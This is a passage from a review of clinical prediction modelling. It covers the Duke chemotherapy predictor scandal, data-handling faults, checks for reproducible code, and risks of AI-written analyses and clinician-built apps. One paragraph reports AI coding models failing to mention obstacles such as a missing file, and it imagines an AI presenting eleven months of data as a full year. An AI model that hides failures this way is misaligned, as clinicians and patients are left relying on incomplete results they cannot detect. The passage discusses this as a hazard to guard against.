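| Diabetes in Pima women | Boosted decision trees | 0.84 | 0.84 | Andersen and colleagues |
| Late arrival at hospital after a stroke | Boosting | 0.79 | 0.77 | *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* |

Wolfrath and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the table can't show how often regression performs better. They also gave the two groups equal weight in their regressions, which would make the predicted risks too high, so their results are evidence only about how well the models rank patients by risk.

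Larger reviews also find small differences between machine learning and traditional models. *A systematic review of machine learning applications* (Ramírez Medina, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 studies that used machine learning to predict harm from opioids. In seven of the 15 studies on opioid use after surgery, logistic regression did about as well as the complex methods. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) summarises earlier reviews of models that predict who will develop high blood pressure. One review found an average AUROC of 0.82 for machine learning and 0.78 for traditional models, and another found 0.76 and 0.75. The studies behind these averages differed greatly in their patients and methods, and researchers had externally validated only 9% of the machine-learning models, compared with 27% of the traditional ones.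 Some of machine learning's apparent advantage may therefore come from overly optimistic estimates that researchers have not yet tested on outside data.

Most of these comparisons predate tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. On 38 prediction tasks, Intharah and colleagues found that one such model, TabPFN-3.5, beat two established machine-learning methods by a median of 0.014 to 0.028 in AUROC, a real but small improvement. Complex models are much easier to justify for scans and raw electrocardiograms, where nobody can write down a short list of predictors for a regression to use. With a table of 20 ordinary clinical variables, a team should expect an AUROC gain of a few hundredths at most, and should check that it persists in patients from another hospital.

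### Reviews of risk of bias

Systematic reviewers usually judge prediction studies with PROBAST, a structured set of questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A newer version, PROBAST+AI, also covers machine learning. A rating of high risk of bias means the study's methods could have distorted its results, usually by making the model look better than it is.

Most studies do badly when assessed for risk of bias. One of the reviews that Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo summarise assessed 53 studies of hypertension models and rated four at low risk. Sheehy, Gallanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models for febrile neutropenia and its outcomes*, reviewed 90 studies of febrile neutropenia, a dangerous complication of chemotherapy in which patients have a fever and too few white blood cells. They rated all 90 studies at high risk of bias.

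Problems are most common in the analysis. In the hypertension reviews, about 80% of the ratings for analysis were high risk, compared with 53% for the choice of participants. Studies often discarded patients with missing data or used too many predictors for the number of events. Calibration results were available for only 24 of 162 hypertension models, and Ramírez Medina and colleagues found none in 18 of the 44 opioid studies they reviewed.

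These ratings depend partly on who makes them. A second hypertension review rated 19 of 52 studies at low risk, although it shared many of its studies with the review that found only four. The second review's figure covers only traditional regression models, which may explain some of the difference. When every study in a field fails, as in Sheehy and colleagues' review, the overall rating doesn't help a hospital choose between models.

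External validation gives a better idea of how much the faults matter. When researchers tested hypertension models on new patients, the AUROC typically fell by 0.05 to 0.10, and the models tended to overestimate risk. The most thoroughly tested model, the Framingham hypertension score, had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.84 in 17 validations, so it was almost useless in one population and good in another. None of the hypertension reviews found a study of whether using any of the 162 models improved patients' care.

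## Writing and testing the analysis code

The safeguards described so far depend on the program doing what its author intended. A team can recruit enough patients, keep its test data separate and check the model's calibration, and still give doctors wrong predictions because a list of names was shifted by one row. Statistical reviewers rarely catch such a fault, because they read a description of the method and don't see what the computer did.

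### The Duke chemotherapy predictors

In 2006 the Duke University physician Anil Potti, his senior colleague Joseph Nevins and others published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a particular patient. It used the NCI60, a standard panel of cancer cell lines. The US government publishes data on how every drug in use affects these cell lines. For each drug, the team picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to build a model that could be applied to patients' tumours. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work.

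Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two of the centre's statisticians to examine it. The statisticians couldn't reproduce the results from the published description, so they worked backwards from the figures and data files to infer what the Duke team had done. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes what they found.

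The published list of 45 genes for the drug cisplatin did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines. When Baggerly and Coombes used the values one row further down the data table, the two groups separated clearly, and the Duke software reproduced the published figure exactly. The one-row shift accounted for 41 of the genes. The software did not select the other four, which the Duke team had singled out as a biological reason to believe the result, and the dataset contained no measurements for two of them.

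The team also reversed the labels for the drug pemetrexed, marking resistant cell lines "sensitive" and sensitive ones "resistant". A model trained on reversed labels will recommend a drug to the patients the drug is least likely to help. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one such reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source. In one file for doxorubicin, also called adriamycin, the sensitive group included a cell line whose name is short for "adriamycin resistant".

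The doxorubicin test data contained 122 samples, but only 84 were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team published a correction and a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of these were duplicates, and six of the duplicates had contradictory labels.

The Duke team replied that nearly all the mistakes were clerical errors in the posted files and did not affect the predictors. This could be true of a shifted list of names if the software had used the right rows. But Baggerly and Coombes also tried the method without the errors, and its predictions were no better than chance. For the best-performing drug in one study of breast cancer, the published AUROC was 0.943, and their closest reconstruction gave 0.348.

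### The trials and the ignored warnings

Duke was already using the predictors to choose patients' treatment in three trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) gives the enrolment figures from July 2010. Duke and the National Cancer Institute (NCI) had requested the Institute's inquiry.

| Trial | Predictors used | Patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | 56 |
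| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | 47 |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | 24 |

These figures add up to 127 patients, although The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab* (2015) gives the total as 117. In the advanced lung cancer trial, the predictor determined whether a patient received cisplatin or pemetrexed, in either case with a third drug. Duke's ethics board thought the tests posed no significant risk because they were used only to choose between standard treatments.

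Nature Medicine published the statisticians' objections in November 2007, with a reply in which Potti and Nevins called their approach "reproducible and robust". Three journals then rejected further letters. In March 2008, five months after the trial that used the pemetrexed test had opened, Potti wrote in a grant application that the test had not been validated in patients and that using it was probably premature.

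That spring Bradford Perez, a third-year medical student in Potti's laboratory, wrote a memo later published in *The Med Student's Memo* (Perez, 2015). He reported that the laboratory had built one predictor by discarding more than half of 59 cell lines because they didn't fit the model. The team also chose genes before cross-validation, the same kind of leakage that makes random numbers look predictive. Different versions of the laboratory's software gave results too different to all be right, but the team had published papers using several of those versions. Perez asked for all further analysis to stop until someone had checked each predictor.

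According to The Cancer Letter, Nevins and Duke's deans pressed Perez not to take his complaint further and persuaded him to present it as a difference of opinion. Nevins and Potti promised in April 2008 to recheck "each and every dataset" they had posted. Perez gave up authorship of at least four papers and spent an extra year in medical school. Duke later told the Institute of Medicine that no whistleblower had come forward.

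Baggerly and Coombes's 2009 article and questions from the NCI led Duke to suspend the trials that October and hire two outside statisticians. In November, Baggerly sent Duke evidence that all the validation samples in newly posted data were mislabelled. The Institute of Medicine recounts that Nevins asked Duke to keep this evidence from the statisticians, and that Duke agreed because it feared biasing them. The statisticians concluded that the predictors were "viable and likely to succeed", even though they couldn't find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

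The NCI then asked for the cisplatin data and code, and its staff could not reproduce the results. In July 2010 The Cancer Letter revealed that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar, and 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director about the trials. Duke suspended the trials again that month and never reopened them.

People with statistical expertise had worked on the predictors, though none stayed throughout, and the two outside reviewers were statisticians, so a lack of statistical training doesn't fully explain what went wrong. Perez wrote that he didn't claim to know the best way to do the analysis, but he could see inside the laboratory and was willing to believe that something was wrong.

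### Accidents and misconduct

After the NCI's failed attempt, the Duke statistician William Barry looked for the original source of the cisplatin data. The measurements Duke had given the NCI differed from the real ones. The predictor's results were significantly associated with the false measurements and not at all with the true ones.

The team's copy of data on 133 breast cancer patients had the wrong response for 24 of them. The labels of twelve responders and twelve non-responders had been reversed, so the totals of 34 responders and 99 non-responders were still correct. Again, the predictor appeared to work only with the false data.

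In the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct. It concluded that he altered these datasets to make the predictors look more accurate, and that he switched the recorded outcome for 46 of 89 samples in another dataset. He had also written in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. Journals retracted the nine papers listed in the decision, and Duke expected to retract, fully or in part, about two-thirds of the 40 papers it reviewed.

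The decision does not mention the shifted gene lists, and the shift may well have been an accident. Baggerly and Coombes had seen similar mistakes elsewhere. In one dataset, somebody had deleted one spreadsheet cell and moved the rest of the column up, which mislabelled about a third of the data. In another study, three missing files had probably shifted most of the sample names by three places.

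Alterations to the data that all improve the result are more suspicious, but they don't prove intent. Researchers check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones, so accidental errors that make a model look better are more likely to go unnoticed. An automatic test can catch accidental errors, but someone who falsifies data can make it pass the test. To detect falsification, somebody else has to obtain the data from the original source.

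Dyer (2015) reports in *Duke University settles lawsuits alleging that patients were harmed in chemotherapy trials* that eight lawsuits by patients or their estates alleged that the trials had exposed the patients to unnecessary and harmful chemotherapy. Duke settled the lawsuits, but the settlements don't establish that the predictors injured anyone. If the predictors were no better than chance, the patients were in effect assigned standard drugs at random after being told that a test had chosen the drug for them.

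### QRISK2 and the lost COVID-19 cases

Two faults in England that did not involve machine learning affected many more people. One was the error in TPP's version of the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator. TPP told Digital Health that some clinical codes were already missing from the calculator when the company integrated it. There were also mistakes in translating QRISK2's codes into the different set used in TPP's patient records.

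TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The company expected little extra work for GPs, but GP leaders told Pulse that GPs might have to speak to most of these patients. In a letter signed by Geddes, NHS England gave priority to patients who weren't taking statins and whose recalculated risk had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

It would be hard to estimate how many heart attacks or strokes the error caused. The new scores used current records, so a higher score could simply mean the patient had grown older. Statins had also lowered the cholesterol of patients taking them, so GPs could no longer tell what those patients' untreated risk would have been.

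The other fault occurred in autumn 2020, when Public Health England was using spreadsheets to transfer positive COVID-19 tests. Fetzer and Graeber explain in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* that some files reached their maximum size, which cut off the remaining cases. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures. These people all received their test results as normal, but contact tracers didn't get their details until staff found the problem and transferred the outstanding cases, which they finished by 3 October.

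Largely by chance, some areas had more missing cases than others, so Fetzer and Graeber compared later outcomes in otherwise similar areas. Their *Non-Technical Summary* estimates that the delay was associated with more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths. That is about eight infections for every delayed case, which is possible only if the infections spread through several rounds of contacts. The estimate would be too high if the virus was already spreading faster in the areas with more missing cases, which is a concern because three-quarters of the missing cases came from the last three days.

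Public Health England called the estimates "misleading", according to City A.M.'s *Excel glitch “propelled England to a different stage of the pandemic”*. A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, included one natural experiment on a contact-tracing failure. It classed that experiment as "not suggestive" of a benefit from tracing and the overall evidence as inconclusive. The number of deaths is therefore not well established, unlike the number of lost cases.

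### A working procedure

After their investigation, Baggerly and Coombes changed how their own group worked, mostly in simple ways. Together with standard software practice, their changes suggest a procedure that a small clinical team can follow:

1. Keep the raw data in a shared location where nobody edits them, and make every change with a script. A deleted spreadsheet cell leaves no trace, but anyone can read the line of code that removes a patient.
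2. Put the scripts under version control, and record which version produced each result.
3. Run the code on a few invented patients for whom somebody has worked out the correct answers by hand.
4. Add assertions, which are lines of code that stop the program if something that should be true is false. For example, joining two tables should not change the number of patients unless the team expects it to. Assertions can also check units: a creatinine level of 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L, so a limit on plausible values will catch a laboratory that reports in the other unit.
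5. Label groups with words such as "sensitive" and "resistant" instead of 0 and 1, and match records by patient identifier, never by their order in a file.
6. Record the software environment, meaning the version of the programming language and of every package. In the language R, a single command lists them.
7. Before anyone uses the results, have a second person rerun the whole analysis from the raw data, preferably on another computer.

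Baggerly and Coombes's group writes most of its reports in a format that combines text with code, so rerunning a report recalculates its results. They say this takes time to set up but often saves time when they have to change an analysis months later. They also report that it improved reproducibility "markedly", but give no measurements. This format is just as necessary when an AI system has written the code.

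This example shows how a small test can catch a shifted row. The probe names, which identify the measured genes, are those Baggerly and Coombes use to illustrate the cisplatin error, but the values are invented.

| Row | Probe | Value in the raw data | Value in the shifted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 200075_s_at | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| 98 | 200076_at | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Both columns contain plausible numbers, so a person could easily look at the shifted file without noticing anything wrong. This test, written in Python, looks up each probe by name in both files and compares the values:

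```python
import pandas as pd

raw = pd.read_csv("raw_values.csv", index_col="probe")
used = pd.read_csv("values_used.csv", index_col="probe")

for probe in used.index:
    assert used.loc[probe].equals(raw.loc[probe]), f"Wrong values: {probe}"
```

Here the program would stop at the first probe, because 5.3 and 8.1 don't match. It would also stop if a probe was missing from the raw data, as was the case for two of the four unexplained genes in the cisplatin list. The two files need to list the same samples in the same order, and the team has to run the test before it rescales the values.

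The test wouldn't catch reversed labels, since every value would still be next to the right name. To catch them, the team needs to check the data against a fact it already knows. A domain expert is often the best person to suggest that fact, even if somebody else writes the code.

| Fault | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Reversed labels for doxorubicin | The cell line named for its resistance to the drug must be in the resistant group |
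| Duplicate and contradictory samples | Each sample appears once and has one label |
| QRISK2 misreading codes | Invented patients, at least one for each diagnosis code, get the same risk from their records as from manual entry |
| COVID-19 cases cut off | The number of cases received equals the number sent |
| 24 false responses among 133 patients | Each patient's response matches a copy obtained directly from the hospital that recorded it |

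For the last fault, comparing totals would not have helped, because the false data had the right number of responders.

### Rerunning published analyses

Outsiders often can't repeat a published analysis. Baggerly and Coombes cite a 2009 survey by Ioannidis and colleagues of 18 papers in Nature Genetics, which required authors to deposit their raw data. Ten of the analyses still could not be reproduced, even in principle. The survey is too small and old to be a good guide to current rates, but it shows that data without the code and a full description of the method is often not enough to reproduce an analysis.

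Access to data and code let the NCI find problems in two Duke predictors. The agency had allowed a trial to evaluate one of them, Potti's lung cancer predictor, without having the data and code, although it did not let the predictor guide treatment. It obtained them two years later. According to the Institute of Medicine, NCI staff then found that the model was unstable and that they could not reproduce the results of a check done before the trial was approved. The NCI also could not reproduce the results supporting the other predictor, the cisplatin test.

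Code can give the same answer every time it runs and still be wrong. Baggerly and Coombes reproduced the published cisplatin figure perfectly, which helped them confirm that the gene list was off by one row. Anyone who used Duke's false cisplatin measurements would have found the same significant association every time. The code behind the retracted cancer microbiome paper also ran without trouble.

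A successful rerun therefore shows only that the result follows from the data and code supplied. In 2008, Perez had suggested a stronger check, in which independent researchers would obtain the validation data from the original sources instead of the laboratory and test the predictors without knowing the outcomes. In a hospital, the second person can do the equivalent by extracting the records again instead of accepting the first analyst's file. This takes longer, but it can reveal lost rows, mistranslated codes and altered outcomes that a rerun on the same file would repeat.

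## Using AI systems to write analyses and clinical apps

A clinician who has never programmed can now describe an analysis or an app in ordinary language and have an AI system write it. This is called vibe coding when the user doesn't review the code. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a model for evaluating such software in health care, distinguishes vibe coding from AI-assisted programming, in which somebody checks what the AI system writes. The framework cites the programmer Simon Willison's rule that you should never release code other people will rely on unless you could explain it to someone else, which a clinician who can't read code can't do.

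AI systems are now good programmers. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. In *The Hard Part Isn't Vibe Coding* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health), Trishan Panch, who teaches a course on building AI tools for health care, says AI can write code at a professional level, so many more people can create software. But Anthropic's engineers increasingly spend their time directing and reviewing the model's work, and a clinic may have nobody who can do that.

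Clinical researchers already use AI systems to write analyses and apps. *The VIBE-HI framework* describes a protein analysis platform that a researcher built in June 2025 with four prompts, in under ten minutes and for less than two dollars. In March 2026, ophthalmologists reported a formula for planning laser eye surgery, which they had developed from data on 1,268 eyes entirely through conversation with an AI system.

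So AI systems now largely make up for a user's lack of programming skill. They are less reliable at choosing a sound statistical method or making a program safe to use, and an untrained user often can't tell when they have done either badly.

### Tests on statistical work

Several research groups have built sets of problems to test how well AI systems do statistics. *DARE* (2026) introduces RStatBench, 100 analysis tasks in the programming language R, including some from biostatistics and epidemiology. The correct outputs come from running existing scripts. *StatABench* (2026) includes 30 open-ended problems in which the system has to analyse realistic data and write a report. Another AI system grades the reports, so an error that both systems tend to overlook could go unnoticed.

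P-Bench, from *Fisher-R1* (2026), is closer to what a clinician needs. It gives an AI system real scientific data and a question, and the system must choose a statistical test, run it, report a p-value and decide whether the result is significant. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) The correct answers come from a reference analysis of the same data. *Fisher-R1* reports that AI systems can make subtle errors even when the question is well defined, and expresses doubt that they can yet be trusted to make discoveries without supervision.

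Such an error could arise if researchers gave 100 patients a new eye treatment and 100 the old one, then measured both eyes of each patient. If a patient's two eyes always respond alike, the second eye adds no information. A program that treats the 400 eyes as 400 independent patients would turn a p-value of about 0.13 into about 0.03, making an unconvincing result look statistically significant. The program would run normally and produce a tidy table, so the clinician would see no sign of the error.

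In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) had three AI models write 450 short programs for construction safety, using requests phrased as non-technical users might phrase them. About 45% of the programs that ran gave wrong results without an error message. For GPT-4o-Mini, it was about 56%.

These rates are a poor guide to medicine in late 2026. The models were small and newer ones have since surpassed them, each had only one attempt with no chance to correct its work, and an AI system did part of the grading. Even so, a user who checked only whether these programs ran would have missed every silent fault.

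These tests examine AI systems working alone, but expert supervision may help less than one would hope. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert analysts worked with AI systems that had randomly assigned preferences about the analysis, such as which outcome to measure, which patients to include and how to weight them. The analysts followed these preferences in 86% of their choices. If each choice had two options, they would have matched the preferences about half the time by chance. Since the preferences were random, the analysts had no good reason to follow them so often. A clinician with less statistical training would probably find it even harder to disagree with the system.

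*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* concludes from earlier research that AI-written analyses are also sensitive to how the user specifies the task. The title of *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) states its main finding, which suggests that technical knowledge remains useful even when the user writes no code. The study mostly tested apps with a visible interface, so it provides less evidence about statistical work.

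### Hidden choices and silent workarounds

Beginners can spot mistakes more easily in an app with a visible interface than in an analysis. They can press a button, see that it does the wrong thing and ask for a correction. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a professor of primary education with no programming experience who got a working app this way, in Romanian, although the tool made significant mistakes. In an analysis, by contrast, an AUROC of 0.84 looks the same whether or not the test patients' records leaked into the training data.

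Heather Mattie of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health warns that describing a task in plain English makes this worse. People may not notice that they are also deciding which patients to include, which data matter and what the program should optimise. If they leave a decision out, the AI system has to make it for them.

Suppose a clinician asks for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Among 100 very ill patients, 20 are readmitted and 40 die at home without returning. The request doesn't mention deaths, so the program could handle them in at least three ways:

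| What the program does with the 40 deaths | Risk it learns for very ill patients |
|---|---|
| Counts them as "not readmitted" | 20% |
| Leaves these patients out | 33% |
| Counts death as a bad outcome along with readmission | 60% |

All three versions run without errors. The first may be right for planning beds, but using its score to decide who gets a nurse's visit would be dangerous, because patients who die at home would count as successes. The clinician is well qualified to choose among the versions but may never learn that more than one was possible.

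AI systems may also fail to report that something went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two new models, reports that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

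The danger for a clinician is a result that looks complete but isn't. If a hospital supplies twelve monthly files and the system can't open the one for January, it might analyse the other eleven and present the result as a full year. Clinicians can add their own instructions, such as telling the system to stop when a file won't open and to list every record it leaves out. These instructions may work less well than OpenAI's, so it is still worth comparing the number of patients in each month with the hospital's own count. This check requires no programming and would show that January is missing.

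### The patient records that anyone could open

Access rules are even harder for a non-programmer to check, because an app can work correctly for its owner while letting strangers in. In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (2026), the Swiss developer Tobias Brunner describes discovering a case as a patient. Brunner writes that somebody at a medical practice watched a video about how easy it was to build software with AI, then had a coding agent write a patient management system to use instead of an established product, imported all the existing patient data and published the app on the internet.

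widal, in *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, a commentary on the case, gives the technical details. Within thirty minutes Brunner had full access to every patient's record and could change the records as well as read them. The whole app was a single web page connected to an online database with no access control. It also had a feature for sending recordings of appointments to two AI services, which wrote summaries.

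A web page runs in the visitor's browser, so anyone who visits can inspect its code and see which database it uses. They can then send requests straight to the database, so hiding a button or adding a password box to the page doesn't protect the records. The database itself has to check who is making each request and which records that person may see. The practice's staff would have noticed nothing wrong, since they were supposed to see all the records. An engineer would have thought to test the database as an outsider.

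Other builders have made the same kind of mistake. eWeek's *Thousands of AI 'Vibe Coding' Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* reports that researchers found many vibe-coded apps open on the internet, some with medical records, patient conversations or hospital work assignments. About 40% of the exposed apps appeared to contain sensitive data. That figure covers only exposed apps, so it doesn't show how common the fault is among all vibe-coded apps.

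### Where patient data go

Pasting a table of patient records into a chatbot usually sends them outside the hospital to the company that runs the chatbot. Tahoe Forest Health System in California learned on 18 September 2026 that an employee had entered identifiable patient data into ChatGPT for analysis. According to the health system's statement, summarised in Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026), the data included patients' last names and first initials, record numbers, main complaints, diagnoses, and arrival and discharge times. Tahoe Forest has not said how many patients were affected. It has since restricted AI platforms on its network and retrained staff.

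The employee apparently had an ordinary motive, which was to get an analysis done. Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). They were patients of its Bayview Medical Center (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*).

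Ethics approval doesn't keep patient data off AI platforms. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that on 25 May somebody accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform during a study its ethics board had approved. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. It contained no Social Security numbers or financial information, but the organisation still asked for the data to be deleted from the platform and notified the public. Deleting the names from a spreadsheet therefore doesn't make it safe to upload.

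Whether a tool is allowed depends on the hospital's arrangement with the company as well as on the software. The law firm Holland & Hart explains that under US privacy law, a company that receives or stores patient data on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" with its own legal duties. The hospital needs a contract with the company that covers those data, and an employee's personal chatbot account doesn't provide one.

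Hospitals have different rules on AI chatbots. UCI Health told its staff not to enter patient information or clinical questions into any of them, because it did not yet have one that complied with the law. OpenAI has announced tools that let health care organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). A ban is simple to explain, but staff who have a spreadsheet to analyse will be tempted to ignore it unless the hospital offers an approved alternative.

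### The case for clinician-built software

Even so, clinicians have good reasons to build some of their own tools. Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, point out that medicine has many software problems that no company will solve, because the market is too small or the problem seems too minor. The clinicians who have these problems understand them best. A rough working version also reveals faults that would not show up in a written request, and gives a professional developer something concrete to improve.

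One example is a calculator for eye injections. Patients with certain eye diseases get injections every 4 to 16 weeks, and at each visit the doctor lengthens or shortens the interval by 2 to 4 weeks. Because patients often come late, the doctor first has to work out how long it has been since the last injection. A clinician took less than fifteen minutes to build an app that does this calculation. It saves about 30 seconds per patient, which would be 20 minutes in a clinic of 40 patients.

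Another example is the Cataract Calendar, which won a 2024 competition run by Moorfields Eye Hospital's innovation forum. After eye surgery, patients may have to take up to three kinds of drops on different schedules, some of which taper off. Studies with electronic monitors found that patients took only about half of their doses on average. Staff enter which eye the surgeon operated on, the date of surgery and whether the patient has diabetes, and the app produces a month-by-month calendar that patients can print. Its makers have collected comments from patients but have not yet tested whether the calendar improves how they use their drops.

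Medical physicists have had similar success with an internal tool. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, by Wang, Aramburu Núñez and colleagues, describes an app that tracks the radioactive seeds used to treat tumours. Physicists supervised the AI system throughout, and their colleagues with minimal coding experience could later modify the app themselves. Their ability to do so matters because small hospital apps often fall out of use when the only person who understands them leaves.

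In these reports, enthusiasts describe their own projects, so the reports can't show how often such projects fail. *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) is a rarer kind of report. It describes a physician who built a chatbot to question patients before appointments, put it into use and then abandoned it. Nassehi suggests, as ideas for further research, that clinicians may be slow to adopt such tools and that chatbots are unsuitable for deciding how urgently patients need care.

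Despite the phrase "no coding experience", Ong and colleagues call a grounding in the basics of coding and software development perhaps the most essential requirement for clinicians. They also warn that beginners may feel confident in a program that is becoming impossible to maintain. Somebody reviewed the code of even the fifteen-minute calculator and checked its results before use. By contrast, *Clinician-Led Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Singh, Balavignesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the tools "ready for responsible deployment" by clinicians without traditional programming knowledge. Brunner's case is a reason to prefer Ong and colleagues' more cautious view for anything that stores patient data.

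### What a working demonstration leaves out

Loading Dose AI reports that a cardiologist used an AI coding tool to make an app for patients within a week, then published an article in the journal NEJM AI on what the demonstration had left out. PostVisit.ai, an app that helps patients after a consultation, fits this description. Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist based in Belgium, built it in seven days and came third in a competition with 13,000 applicants, according to ICT&Health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026).

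Nedoszytko is not a typical clinician, as he had worked in computing for more than 20 years and had already built medical record systems. Even so, in NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Abridge's Dr. Michal Nedoszytko on Physicians Who Build Software*, he distinguishes between making software and making it safe, and argues that engineers, privacy protections and rigorous delivery are still essential in clinical settings. Anthropic (2026), which organised the competition, lists the subjects of a talk he gave about the app, including connecting it to hospital records, complying with US privacy law, and why engineers matter more than before.

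A demonstration can avoid these problems because it needs only one invented patient, whose record the builder has typed in, and one user, who knows which buttons to press. In a hospital, the app has to fetch the right record for each of thousands of patients, refuse access to people who shouldn't see those records, and keep working after the next update to the records system. John Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital, speaking at the same Harvard event as Panch and Mattie, said it was "very easy to vibe code a prototype" but very different to deploy one across a hospital.

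### What to build alone, with an engineer or with formal approval

Ong and colleagues divide clinician-built tools into three tiers, according to who uses them and what a failure could affect.

| Tier | Use | Examples | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The builder's own use, with no patient data and no effect on clinical decisions | Date calculator, personal teaching tool | The builder tests the tool and keeps the prompts and dated versions |
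| 2 | Administrative or workflow use by a team, with at most an indirect effect on care | Scheduling tool for a department | A second person reviews the logic, a named person maintains the tool, and the builder tells the IT or data protection team |
| 3 | Use by patients, use of identifiable data, or a direct effect on clinical decisions | Risk calculator, chatbot for patients | Formal validation, review by the hospital, a professional developer and possibly approval as a medical device |

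The tier boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Ong and colleagues put the injection calculator in Tier 1 because only its builder uses it and the arithmetic is simple. But the doctor uses the result to choose the next interval, so a wrong answer could affect treatment. Suppose a version of the app accepted typed dates, and a doctor entered the last injection, on 5 June 2026, as 05/06/2026. If the app used the American order, it would read the date as 6 May. At a visit on 31 July, it would give an interval of just over 12 weeks instead of 8. A doctor who wanted to extend the interval by 2 to 4 weeks would then book the next injection in 14 to 16 weeks instead of 10 to 12. The real app has fields for selecting dates, which makes this mistake less likely.

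Builders can also underestimate their app's tier. In Pursuit's *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, a GP with no coding experience describes a checklist for patients, a tool that sends health tips to their phones and a platform that checks a GP's treatment plan against guidelines. All three would belong in Tier 3, because patients use the first two and the third could change a doctor's decision.

The app tiers also suggest a sensible way to treat AI-written analyses. A clinician working alone can explore public or invented data. If a team plans to publish or act on an analysis of real patient data, a statistician needs to approve the method and a second person needs to rerun the code. An analysis belongs in Tier 3 if it produces a model that will influence care.

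A clinician who starts such a project could proceed as follows:

1. Decide the tier before writing the first prompt. If the tool will store patient data, connect to hospital systems or be reachable from the internet, involve an engineer from the start. Ong and colleagues "strongly recommend" a professional developer for Tier 3 in one passage and require one in another, and Brunner's case supports the stricter version.
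2. Write down the choices the AI system would otherwise make. For a prediction model, these include which patients it covers, the moment of prediction, the outcome, and what happens to patients who die or have missing data. A statistician can check a page of such decisions much faster than a finished program.
3. Build with invented patients. The AI system usually needs only the column names and a few made-up rows to write an analysis, which an approved person can then run on the real data inside the hospital. A coding agent that can open the folder with the real records may send their contents to its provider, so those files should be somewhere the agent can't reach.
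4. Tell the AI system to stop at any obstacle and to list every assumption, failed step and excluded record. Then compare the number of patients at each stage with a count from another source.
5. Test cases with known answers, including awkward ones. From 2 March to 27 April 2026 is exactly 8 weeks, but British clocks go forward in between. A program that counts the hours, divides by 24 and rounds down will give 7 weeks and 6 days. It would give the right answer for most other dates, so a few casual tests might never reveal the fault.
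6. For anything with a login, have an engineer try to reach the data without one. The builder can open the app in a private browser window to see whether patient records appear, but this finds only the crudest faults and would not reveal an unprotected database behind a working login page.
7. Get formal approval before any patient uses a Tier 3 tool or any clinician relies on it. In the UK, software counts as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease or injury, and this applies equally to software that a doctor made in an afternoon.
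8. Decide the tier again whenever the tool gains users or functions. If the doctor with the injection calculator sends it to the rest of the clinic, it needs a second reviewer and somebody responsible for fixing it.

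## What journals require before publishing a study

Journal editors and reviewers rarely see an analysis run, so they depend on what authors tell them. Researchers have written checklists of what a machine-learning paper should disclose and what a critical reader should look for, and some journals expect authors to use them. The checklists make a weak study easier to recognise, but some problems can still go unnoticed.

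### Four checklists

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline that lists what a published study should disclose if it develops or tests a clinical prediction model, with or without machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) contains 27 items, some with several parts. Authors should describe where and when the data came from, who would use the model, how they chose the number of patients, and how well the model performs in important subgroups. They should also give details of the full model so that others can test it.

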